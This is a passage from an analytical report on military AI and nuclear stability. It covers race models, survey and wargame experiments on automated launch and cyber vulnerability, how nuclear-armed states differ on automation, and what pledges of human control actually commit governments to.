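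Direct lines between governments can help end a crisis, as they did in the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. The ceasefire followed a telephone call from Pakistan's director of military operations to his Indian counterpart. As voice cloning improves, governments will need a way to verify who is speaking on these lines.

### Why the evidence stays thin

Nobody has firmly traced an escalation to AI in any of these cases. Iran and Ukraine have no nuclear weapons, so their enemies did not have to fear a nuclear first strike from them. In both wars, leaders had also already chosen to fight, so the fighting shows little about how AI would affect two governments still trying to avoid war.

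Almost every account of these events comes from someone with an interest in how they are portrayed. Palantir has an interest in defending its product, and Ukraine's security service in publicising its operation. Iran's ambassador told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that military technology was raising the risks of escalation and miscalculation, in a speech accusing the United States and Israel of aggression. The ambassador may be right, but the speech is not independent evidence. The American officials who described the Chinese ship and the Minab inquiry spoke anonymously, and many of the details come from newspapers summarising each other's reports.

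Better access might not settle these questions. Kreps notes that when AI-assisted targeting leaves no reliable logs, commanders cannot reconstruct which inputs led to a recommendation. Units also adopt commercial tools without formal approval, as the analyst in the ship case may have done. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot the analyst used was a commercial product or a government system. An AI error that officers caught early, or never noticed, would probably leave no public trace.

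### When better information held a side back

In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile until it crashed. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. That November a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early news reports blamed Russia. NATO had followed the missile on radar, and within a day the alliance and Poland said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile.

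In both cases a state under pressure to retaliate could see what had happened and chose to wait. No public account credits AI with either judgement. The two cases are still the best support for the hope that AI could make crises safer, because software can track a single missile quickly and accurately. Poland and its allies had a day to compare their data. Pakistan had much less time, but its leaders did not have to rush because it was a lone missile that did little damage.

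The case of the Chinese ship is less reassuring. Better information stopped the boarding, but it came from people who went back and read a report that AI had got wrong, after the aircraft had taken off.

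## Models and experiments on why states accept risky systems

Governments rarely explain why they adopt risky military systems, so researchers have looked for the reasons using formal models, surveys and games. They have mostly studied competition, in which a state may knowingly deploy a system that is not ready because it fears that a rival will deploy one first.

### A race with a shared disaster

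*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a multi-period race between two states for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3, which the other can see.

1. Each state either waits or deploys the technology. If it deploys, it chooses any version up to the most capable one it knows how to build.
2. The state with the more capable version makes the first attempt, which can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. After a harmless failure the other state makes its attempt.
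3. If nobody has won and there has been no disaster, each state may learn enough to move up a level, and a new period begins.

A more capable version of the technology makes a state more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster, such as an unintended nuclear war. A state can reduce the danger by deploying a less advanced version than its level allows, which it understands better, or by waiting to learn more. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, and both sides get −1 if there is a disaster. The payoff for losing is between 0 and −1, so a disaster is always worse than defeat. Stafford and colleagues use "enmity" to mean how much a state loses from defeat.

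Enmity is the only reason to sacrifice safety in this model. Greater enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might.

The effect of falling behind depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind a state is. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly, those far behind give up, and those only somewhat behind can win only by cutting corners. When the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the shared risk therefore falls if the laggard catches up. When they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up.

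This complicates the case for slowing a rival down. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips partly to keep them from the Chinese military. In the model, such a policy makes the race safer if it leaves China too far behind to win by taking risks, but more dangerous if it leaves a hostile China close enough to do so. The model does not show which case applies to China today.

Leaders have knowingly made this kind of trade-off before. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe advance authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and they could not reach him. He knew that this could let "something foolish down the chain of command" start a nuclear war. Because the decision was secret, it was apparently meant to help win a war rather than deter one.

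### How safety research can raise the risk

The least intuitive result is that making the most powerful version of a technology safer can increase total risk. Each deployment becomes less risky, but states may also deploy that version when they would otherwise have chosen something more cautious, and total risk rises if this second effect is larger.

A simplified one-round race shows how states can come to accept risky systems. Suppose two states each choose between a cautious version of an autonomous drone, which needs an operator's approval to attack, and a bold version, which does not. The bold version always beats the cautious one, and if both states choose the same version, each has an even chance of winning. Only the winner's drone can cause a disaster, and the chance is 5% if it is the cautious version. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 100, and losing the race reduces the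 loser's payoff by 30.

Suppose two rival states each choose between a cautious and a bold version of a military system, and each loses 100 in a disaster and 30 in a defeat. If both are cautious, there is a 5% risk of disaster, and otherwise each has an even chance of defeat. Each therefore expects to lose 5 from disaster and about 14 from defeat (0.95 × 0.5 × 30), or 19 in all. A state that switches to the bold version while its rival stays cautious is certain to win unless it causes a disaster. If the bold version has a 25% chance of disaster, switching means an expected loss of 25, so both states stay cautious. If engineers cut that chance to 15%, switching means an expected loss of only 15, so both states switch. The total risk of disaster then rises from 5% to 15%, and each state expects to lose about 28, so the improvement leaves both worse off.

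| Cost of losing | Risk of the bold version | What both states deploy | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | Cautious | 5% |
| 30 | 15% | Bold | 15% |
| 30 | 4% | Bold | 4% |
| 60 | 25% | Bold | 25% |
| 60 | 15% | Bold | 15% |

When losing is less harmful, safety research reduces the total risk only once it makes the bold version about as safe as the cautious one. When losing is more harmful, both states would choose the bold version even without the research, so every safety improvement reduces the total risk. Stafford and colleagues also find in their full model that safety research is more likely to reduce total risk when enmity is high.

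In this example, both states stay cautious at 25% only if each trusts the other to do so. A state that expects its rival to be bold does better to be bold too, whatever the risk, because otherwise it is sure to lose. Stafford and colleagues examine the safest outcome that the states could settle on, so their results describe a best case.

The example assumes that governments know the risks, but they often will not, because they have to test much military AI on simulated data. If both states thought the bold version's risk was 15% when it was really 25%, they would deploy it and face a 25% risk, so a flawed safety test could do more harm than no test.

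Models of a race for one decisive prize fit some military uses of AI better than others. Software that could find nearly all of an opponent's missiles might come close to such a prize, but a tool that summarises intelligence reports would not. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) presents a related model in which races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. When states in the model learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if the gap is wide but cut safety drastically if it is narrow. On balance, openness reduces the risk unless small leads are very decisive. This suggests that governments would gain most from openness about the many modest uses of AI, and could lose from it where one breakthrough might be decisive.

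### People in an artificial race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people recruited online play a race in pairs, as rival companies. In every round each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two shared them if they tied. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe rounds, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

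Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that players would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction, and the rates of unsafe choices were almost identical in the 60% and 90% groups.

The payoffs may explain why, because a single unsafe choice gained a player so much that the difference between the groups hardly mattered. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also plays safe throughout earns 59 points, which is half the prize plus one point a round. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins the whole prize unless there is a setback, and the chance of a setback is only 10% even in the 90% group. That player's expected earnings are about 99 points in the 90% group and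 about 103 in the 60% group.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players responded to their rivals. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe choice. The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. Players who had just played safe against a safe rival were less likely to turn unsafe the further ahead they were, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In the estimates, though, players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival were slightly more likely to make another the further ahead they were.

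These patterns came from a search after the planned tests had failed, so they are best treated as predictions for a new experiment. The experiment also does not test the race model's main results, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the model hurts both sides, and the experiment did not vary how hostile the players were.

Players in the experiment copied each other's choices, and a safe choice by one made the other more likely to return to safety. The race model leaves this out because Stafford and colleagues consider only strategies that depend on each state's current knowledge, so their states cannot copy or punish a rival's earlier choices. If governments behave the same way as the players, visible restraint could spread. However, the players could see every choice their rival had made, and restraint in military software is hard to see.

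### Automated launch as a threat

In brinkmanship, a state wants its opponent to see the danger, rather than accepting it to gain speed as it would in a race. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that a leader could make the threat more believable by handing the launch decision to a computer, which does not fear retaliation. They compare this with a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

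Raising alert levels or delegating authority to officers also increases the risk of war, but a person still has to decide to fire. Automation leaves some human choice too, since a leader has to build the system, switch it on and refrain from overriding it. An automated system would also be useless as a threat if the opponent did not know about it, as happened with the Soviet Perimeter system. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader could demonstrate the system, announce it publicly or tell the opponent privately.

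In an experiment to test the argument, people in Britain were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO attacks Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch as soon as it detects a NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence confirm that the order is real. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat, a measure of its credibility, and said whether they would support attacking anyway, a measure of its effectiveness. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

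| Participants | Credibility of the automated threat | Effectiveness of the automated threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 percentage points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed an attack, against 11% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference: about 39% for both | Higher: support for an attack was 9 points lower |

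The 2023 survey stated explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the two later studies because a real system might have an override. The effects in those studies were less consistent.

The MPs thought Russia equally likely to fire in both versions but were less willing to attack when a computer was in control. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible reasons. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an automated system, and so keener to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down in the face of something unprecedented. Both reasons differ from the theory's original explanation, that automation makes a threat easier to believe. MPs also did not think an accidental launch significantly more likely under automation, so the result does not support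 the idea that they backed down because of a greater risk of accident.

The numbers are also small, since nine percentage points of 117 MPs is about ten people. The result is statistically significant, and showing each MP both versions helps a small study detect differences, but a larger sample could easily change the size of the effect. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a shorter account for a general audience, that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That is true of the first public survey but too simple as a summary of all three.

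Making the threat explicit raised MPs' estimates of the chance of Russian nuclear use more than automating it did. An earlier version of the research, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), included a vague public warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance at 34% after this warning, 38.5% after an explicit threat under Putin's control, and 39.1% after an explicit, automated threat.

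Explicit threats also backfired with the public. Compared with the vague warning, they made people feel more threatened by Russia, more willing to increase defence spending significantly, and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Automated threats had these effects too, but the effects were not significantly larger than those of explicit threats under human control. Schwartz and Horowitz note that people already felt so threatened by any explicit nuclear threat that automation could add little. They did not ask MPs about spending or disarmament.

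In the first survey, however, people thought an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely when a computer was in control. A leader might see this as a reason to avoid such a system, or as extra pressure on the opponent. The other costs would come slowly, because higher defence spending takes years to produce weapons, while a concession might come within days. A leader who thinks mainly about the current crisis could therefore find the tactic attractive even if it weakened the country's position later.

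All three studies measured how the target of a threat would react. None tested whether a leader would want to give up control of nuclear weapons to make such a threat. The benefit to the leader also looks modest, since 42–47% of the public in the first survey still supported attacking Russian forces. Few leaders would risk an accidental nuclear war for a nine-point shift among an opponent's legislators, though a leader about to lose a war might.

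### Vulnerable command and pre-delegation

A state might also automate its launch system because it fears an enemy could disable its command network. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied this fear in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario the neighbour seized a border region. In the second it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

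The researchers told some teams that their own side had a cyber weapon that could probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. They told others that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Some teams heard both, and some heard neither.

| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| It had the cyber weapon | 41% | 21% |
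| Both sides had one | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour had one | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side had one | 28% | 0% |

Every team that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon. Around ten teams, or 9% of all teams in the second scenario, used nuclear weapons. If the cyber weapon had made no difference, the chance that even nine such teams would all have come from the half that had it would be only about 1 in 500.

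This result supports one part of the earlier formula for striking first and casts doubt on another. A weapon that could stop the enemy's retaliation reduces F, the loss from striking first, and teams with one were more willing to strike. Vulnerability should also make teams more willing to strike, because it raises L, the loss from being struck first. But vulnerable teams without a cyber weapon were no more aggressive than teams with neither the weapon nor the vulnerability. In the first scenario, 60% of the players in these vulnerable teams said that the vulnerability made them more cautious with nuclear weapons. Some explained that they doubted whether their own weapons would work, which would also make a first strike less attractive. The game therefore does not show how a state would react if only its ability to retaliate were in danger.

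Vulnerable teams looked for other ways to protect their deterrent, and many delegated authority to use nuclear weapons to lower levels of command, or automated it. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell the neighbour.

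That last order could make the state's deterrent more secure but a crisis more dangerous. It might discourage the neighbour from attacking the network. But a commander who lost contact with the capital would have to judge whether the cause was an attack, a fault or a spy's mistake, and could start a nuclear war by judging wrongly. The neighbour would also learn that breaking into the network could be fatal, perhaps after its spies had already done so.

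The game could not show whether such orders would have worked as deterrents, because the neighbour never responded to the teams' decisions. Schneider and colleagues also made the cyber weapon deliberately powerful, and they acknowledge that a real state would be vulnerable to such a weapon only if it had a highly centralised command network with few backups. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised networks are efficient but can encourage an opponent to escalate deliberately, while complex and entangled ones raise the risk of inadvertent or accidental use. A single AI model that combined all of a state's warning data could turn a complex, entangled network into a highly centralised one.

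### Players, publics and legislators as substitutes for governments

None of these studies observed a government deciding whether to adopt a system. The race experiment came the furthest from doing so. Its players were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, who acted for companies and could lose only what they had earned in the task. It may provide some evidence of how people respond to a rival, but very little of how a defence ministry weighs a risk to its own population.

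Surveys of the public are relevant to state decisions because leaders pay attention to voters. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it. They also cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments, in which elites and the public nearly always responded in the same direction, and in almost 90% of cases to a similar degree. But other studies have found that elites and the public differ considerably in their support for using nuclear weapons, and in Schwartz and Horowitz's research the public's results on credibility and accidents did not hold for MPs.

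MPs are closer to power, though most are not nuclear experts and few would be involved in decisions during a crisis. They are a reasonable guide to the political support a British prime minister could expect for standing firm, but a poor guide to whether a Russian president would automate a launch system, which would depend on different fears, advisers and institutions.

The wargame came closest to a real cabinet, because its players had to argue with one another and agree on a plan. Over half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16% reported nuclear expertise, 18% were students or early in their careers, and 71% were American. The players could also agree more easily than a government, where the armed forces might resist an order to give up control of nuclear weapons, or welcome one that gave them more control.

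The wargame also differs from a real crisis in timing, which matters more for its warning about automation than for its warning about pre-delegation. A team could automate its nuclear forces by writing a sentence on a form. A real cabinet could only switch on a system that already existed, so leaders, officers and engineers would have had to choose automation years earlier, probably in peacetime and for reasons that had little to do with the crisis. Pre-delegation needs much less preparation, and if the weapons have no locks that require a code from the capital, a frightened leader could pre-delegate with a single order.

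## How nuclear-armed states differ in what they automate

The nine nuclear-armed states have had decades to decide how much of their nuclear forces to automate, and they have chosen differently. Russia runs the Perimeter launch system and is testing a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The United States keeps crews in its nuclear bombers. Comparing real governments avoids the main weakness of surveys and games, whose participants don't face the consequences of their choices. But there are only nine to compare, and most keep these systems secret.

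### Vulnerability and distrust

One of Horowitz's two explanations for such differences is vulnerability. A state that expects its weapons to survive an attack can afford to wait, so it gains little from an automatic response and has no reason to risk a software error. A state that doubts it could retaliate after an attack gains more from automation, and Horowitz names North Korea "or even Pakistan" as countries that might be tempted. In the wargame on vulnerable command networks, many teams that feared losing contact with their forces delegated launch authority or automated it, which supports this explanation.

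The other explanation is that autocrats often fear their own soldiers, so they promote officers for loyalty instead of skill and set up rival forces to watch one another, a practice called coup-proofing. A fighter squadron needs pilots, who could turn their weapons on the regime, but a few loyalists in a central command post could run a squadron of drones. An officer who secretly opposes the regime might also refuse to fire nuclear weapons, and a shorter chain of command contains fewer such officers.

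Distrust can also discourage automation. A ruler who fears disloyalty usually wants to decide personally when to use force, and Horowitz thinks this could at first make autocrats sceptical of AI. Although a machine cannot plot a coup, it can fire when the ruler does not want it to, and the ruler depends on the engineers who maintain it.

Distrust of subordinates should lead an autocrat to automate the steps that follow a launch order, because removing people who might disobey strengthens the ruler's control. Automating the order itself would give away the power the ruler most wants to keep, so distrust should lead to this step only if the ruler expects to be dead by the time the order has to be given.

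### Russia

Russia's Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo more than 20 metres long that carries a nuclear warhead. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives its reported range as 10,000 km and describes it as a second-strike weapon, meant for coastal targets after the first exchange of warheads. President Putin announced it in 2018. In October 2025 he said that a Poseidon launched from a submarine in a test had started its reactor for the first time. The *Khabarovsk*, the first of a class of submarines designed to carry Poseidon, went to sea on 17 August 2026.

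Poseidon may still be some way from use. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon "nuclear super torpedo" goes to sea* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed that Poseidon exists as a finished weapon, and that Russia could not test the whole system without risking an environmental disaster. The programme's cost has also led critics to allege that one of its main purposes is to siphon off state funds. Russian specialists quoted in *核弹头+核动力！"波塞冬"鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, expect the first patrols before 2030.

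The vulnerability explanation fits Poseidon's origins. In the early 2000s, Moscow revived a design idea from the 1950s to counter American missile defence, according to the Greek news site Newsit (*Το πυρηνικό υποβρύχιο Khabarovsk έβγαλε στη θάλασσα ο Πούτιν*, 2026). A weapon that arrives underwater avoids the interceptors that might stop the few missiles left after a first strike. But Russia has about 1,700 deployed warheads, some of them on submarines and mobile launchers, and few arsenals would be harder to destroy. Horowitz points instead to Russia's conventional weakness, which could make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it is a different explanation, because a state with weak conventional forces can still have a very secure second strike.

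Russia's Poseidon is too slow to disarm an opponent, because at its estimated speed of 110–130 km/h it would need three to four days to cover its full range. But the long journey could create another danger in a crisis. William Alberque, a former NATO official quoted by Newsit, suggests that Russia could launch one at the start of a crisis and threaten to hit American submarine bases if the United States intervened. The crisis might be over before the weapon arrived, and Russia has not explained whether it could recall one once it was under water.

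A Russian analyst quoted by 凤凰网 describes another possibility, in which Poseidon waits in the ocean and sets off when it receives a signal. Removing the crew also fits the distrust explanation, since nobody on board could refuse. A person would still send the signal, so in this account Poseidon automates carrying out an order, as an autocrat wary of machines would prefer. Nothing published suggests that it uses machine learning to make any decision about nuclear use.

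Perimeter is older, and Russia appears to be renovating it. *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (Есина, 2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, summarises an investigation by Danish and British journalists. Procurement records showed large deliveries of building materials between 2018 and 2024 to a command post deep in the Ural mountains. The American arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis said that the site houses Perimeter's control system and that Russia seems worried about growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at a Norwegian military academy, mentioned the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. The United States first used such bombs there in June 2025, after those deliveries, so the bombing could explain only later work.

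Building materials are evidence of a stronger bunker but not of new software. A stronger bunker would protect Perimeter's duty officers, but it would protect computers just as well.

It is unclear from Russian statements whether those officers remain. In 2018, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov confirmed that Perimeter still worked and that its operators took changing circumstances into account, according to *Автоматика Судного дня*, an article in the tabloid Life.ru. After the journalists' findings appeared in September 2026, the retired colonel Mikhail Khodaryonok told state media that Perimeter "will activate" Russia's nuclear forces if an enemy has struck and nobody can reach the leadership (Тюлюбаева, 2026, *Эксперт Ходаренок объяснил, в чем предназначение российской системы "Периметр"*). Another commentator said that the system has never been off (Белкин, 2026, *Эксперт Казаков*),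 which conflicts with accounts in which the leadership switches it on only in a crisis. Neither commentator spoke for the government, and Russia benefits if foreigners believe that retaliation is certain.

Judging by Perimeter, "second-strike confidence" combines two separate worries. Russia can be fairly sure that many of its missiles would survive and still doubt that anyone would be alive to order their use. Wohlstetter's requirements for a second-strike force included that it receive a decision to retaliate. In the ChinaTalk podcast transcript *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former American official who worked on nuclear policy, argues that Russia automates because its leaders do not trust their people to fire and have a less professional military. This is an outsider's judgement of a rival, and Yarynich, the Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, said instead that the system let leaders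 wait.

### The United States

American policy favours keeping crews on nuclear bombers. In 2016, while the B-21 bomber was in development, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces said it would have a crew and added, "I like the man in the loop . . . very much," particularly for nuclear missions. Russian sources, by contrast, have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers.

In 2021 a national commission on AI recommended that the United States restrict the use of AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire, then at the White House, proposed announcing such a restriction and recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea odd because nobody intended to do otherwise. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a "human in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons or stop using them.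 McGuire thinks the sentence got in almost because officials had more pressing disputes. Congress has since used the annual defence act to call for positive human action in carrying out decisions on nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi, who was the senior White House official for arms control, thinks this could mean that each commander to whom a president delegated a decision would also have to act.

The government therefore gave up little when it adopted the policy, so the policy is good evidence of what the government preferred but weak evidence that it was showing restraint. Both explanations predict this preference. American submarines give the United States an unusually secure second strike, and McGuire says its leaders are confident that crews would obey a launch order and that the command system could survive an attack on the leadership.

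President Eisenhower delegated launch authority to commanders in Europe. Britain, with a much smaller arsenal, prepares for the death of its government by having each prime minister write a letter of instructions to the commander of each missile submarine. Both countries prepared for a broken chain of command, as the vulnerability explanation predicts, but they relied on officers they trusted. Vulnerability may explain whether a state prepares to fight without its leaders, while distrust of its officers may explain whether it gives the job to a machine. This explanation is only a conjecture based on three countries.

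The United States does not extend its restraint to warning systems. It is modernising its nuclear command system, and McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong", because AI would greatly help detection. Agahi notes that existing warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, while operators interpret the results. Future software might compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier ones, or flag sensors with odd readings. Flagging sensors looks especially valuable, because faulty equipment caused several of the Cold War alarms, and a program that only flags broken sensors cannot by itself lead anyone to believe an attack is under way.

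American restraint about automation does not extend to finding other countries' missiles. Vaddi explains that the United States wants its rivals to have a stable second strike in calmer times but would want to find their weapons in a nuclear war, so it would not give up better detection. AI that found mobile launchers might also let the United States assign conventional weapons to targets that now need nuclear ones. Horowitz's explanation is about the risks a state takes with its own forces, and by that measure the most secure state looks the safest. But that state may also do the most to make others insecure, and so give them reasons to automate.

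The American case may also change. McGuire doubts that missile submarines can stay hidden for the next five to ten years. Technical estimates do not support so short a timeline, but if McGuire is right, or if American leaders come to share that doubt, the vulnerability explanation predicts a new American interest in automated response.

### China

The two explanations predict different things for China, whose arsenal is growing quickly. In 2023 the Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030, many of them at higher readiness, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. If vulnerability drives automation, China's interest in risky systems should fall as the arsenal grows, but if distrust does, that interest should continue whatever the arsenal's size. Horowitz adds that Leninist regimes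 such as China's rarely set up rival armed forces, so centralising command through AI would suit them better than it would other autocracies.

China's past fits neither account well. Its leaders apparently accepted a vulnerable deterrent for decades without building any known equivalent of Perimeter. Their desire for control seems to have discouraged automation, because they preferred a vulnerable force to one that might act without them. Poverty and weak technology could also explain the absence, or China may have kept such a system secret.

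Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system, and the Pentagon's annual reports on China's forces describe a planned posture called "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning. The posture is attractive because China has hundreds of missiles in silos at known locations and could launch them before an attack destroyed them. Adding missiles therefore makes China less vulnerable but more dependent on sensors and the software that interprets their data.

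China's armed forces are exploring "intelligentised" warfare, the use of AI at every level of a war. Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023) drew on confidential discussions among experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. It found that all five states saw value in AI for early detection, situational awareness and decision support, though official sources gave few details of their plans. Interest in decision support is therefore not limited to China or to autocracies. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student paper, cites a Brookings assessment that outsiders cannot judge with high confidence how mature China's autonomous weapons are. China's nuclear software is even harder to observe.

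### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India is a democracy with a small arsenal and a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 India's delegate told a UN committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. India also offered to make its no-first-use policy a legal commitment with other states, and has for years sponsored resolutions urging nuclear powers to lower their alert levels. A state that intends to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation needs a command system that survives an attack, but has little use for one that reacts within minutes.

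Pakistan would be a useful test of the vulnerability and distrust explanations. It is weaker than India in conventional forces and would have only minutes of warning, and India's strikes in 2025 came close to its nuclear headquarters. If vulnerability leads states to automate, few have more reason to do so. The distrust explanation predicts much less automation, because the army itself runs the nuclear forces and has little reason to fear that its officers would disobey it on behalf of civilian politicians. Pakistan has published nothing that would show which prediction is right.

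North Korea is vulnerable and autocratic, so both explanations predict automation there. Its September 2022 nuclear law requires its forces to launch a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. This could mean that a computer launches the strike, or that officers follow orders given in advance, which would need no advanced software. The ambiguity may not weaken the threat, because an enemy planning to kill Kim Jong Un would have to allow for retaliation either way.

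### What pledges of human control give up

Public promises are better evidence than speculation about secret systems, if one reads them for what each government is willing to give up. In a July 2022 paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, France, Britain and the United States promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Like the American policy, the promise covers information that is critical to a decision as well as the launch. Presidents Biden and Xi went less far in November 2024, affirming the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had sought such a statement for about two years. Vaddi would not call it an agreement but thought it a success that the same sentence appeared in both countries' accounts of the meeting.

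The broadest text, adopted by the UN General Assembly in late 2025, demanded human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems themselves. It passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, but the other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not.

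The votes do not imply that the six states want machines to launch missiles, since three of them had already promised the opposite. They may have objected to demands from states without nuclear weapons, or to wording that could restrict AI throughout the command system. Their votes still show that they have given up only a use of AI that hardly any government wanted, while keeping their freedom over the uses that most of them do want.

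Votes on military AI in general have become less favourable. Only Russia and North Korea opposed a resolution on it in a 2024 committee vote, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States and Israel joined them in opposing a similar text in the Assembly's 2025 vote. In November 2026 Russia sponsored its own AI resolution, which excluded military uses, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Grantland and colleagues record that the United States and China declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a February 2026 summit, though 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from a conference in early December 2026 on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, where 75 states called for full human control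 of those weapons, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

The newest understanding is broader than the 2024 statement but vaguer. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. In a television interview after returning from China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would cover conventional war, which the 2024 statement did not. China's news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, a proposal about AI in general. Because the American account is fuller than the Chinese one, the understanding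 is weak evidence that either country has given up anything.

Even a state that sincerely promises human control may let software shape a launch decision. Software could merge satellite and radar data, drop the readings that do not fit, and tell a president that an attack is 90% likely. If the president then ordered a launch, a human would still have made the decision. The decision would also have been human if Brzezinski had telephoned Carter during the false alarm of November 1979 and Carter had ordered retaliation. The 2022 wording is meant to address this by covering actions that inform a decision, but an officer who approves a display without being able to check it still counts as a human in the loop.

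Promises also cover little of what follows the first order. Vaddi imagines a president who approves a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region choose when and how to hit each target. McGuire would require a human to make the initial decision but expects delegation after it. Perimeter could also meet a promise of human control if officers in the bunker still turn the final key, and so could North Korea's law. No pledge covers non-nuclear AI systems that search for an opponent's missiles, which may do more than automated launch to make leaders fear a first strike.

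Other governments cannot inspect the software to check whether any of these promises are kept. Horowitz expects states with an insecure second strike to be the least willing to make such promises, because they would gain the most from an automatic launch system. If so, the pledges come mainly from states that had the least need for the systems they renounce. Scharre and Depp still regard China's 2024 commitment as a valuable first step. It also has a practical benefit, because a government that later wanted automated launch would have to hide it or publicly break its promise.

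### Why nine states cannot settle the question

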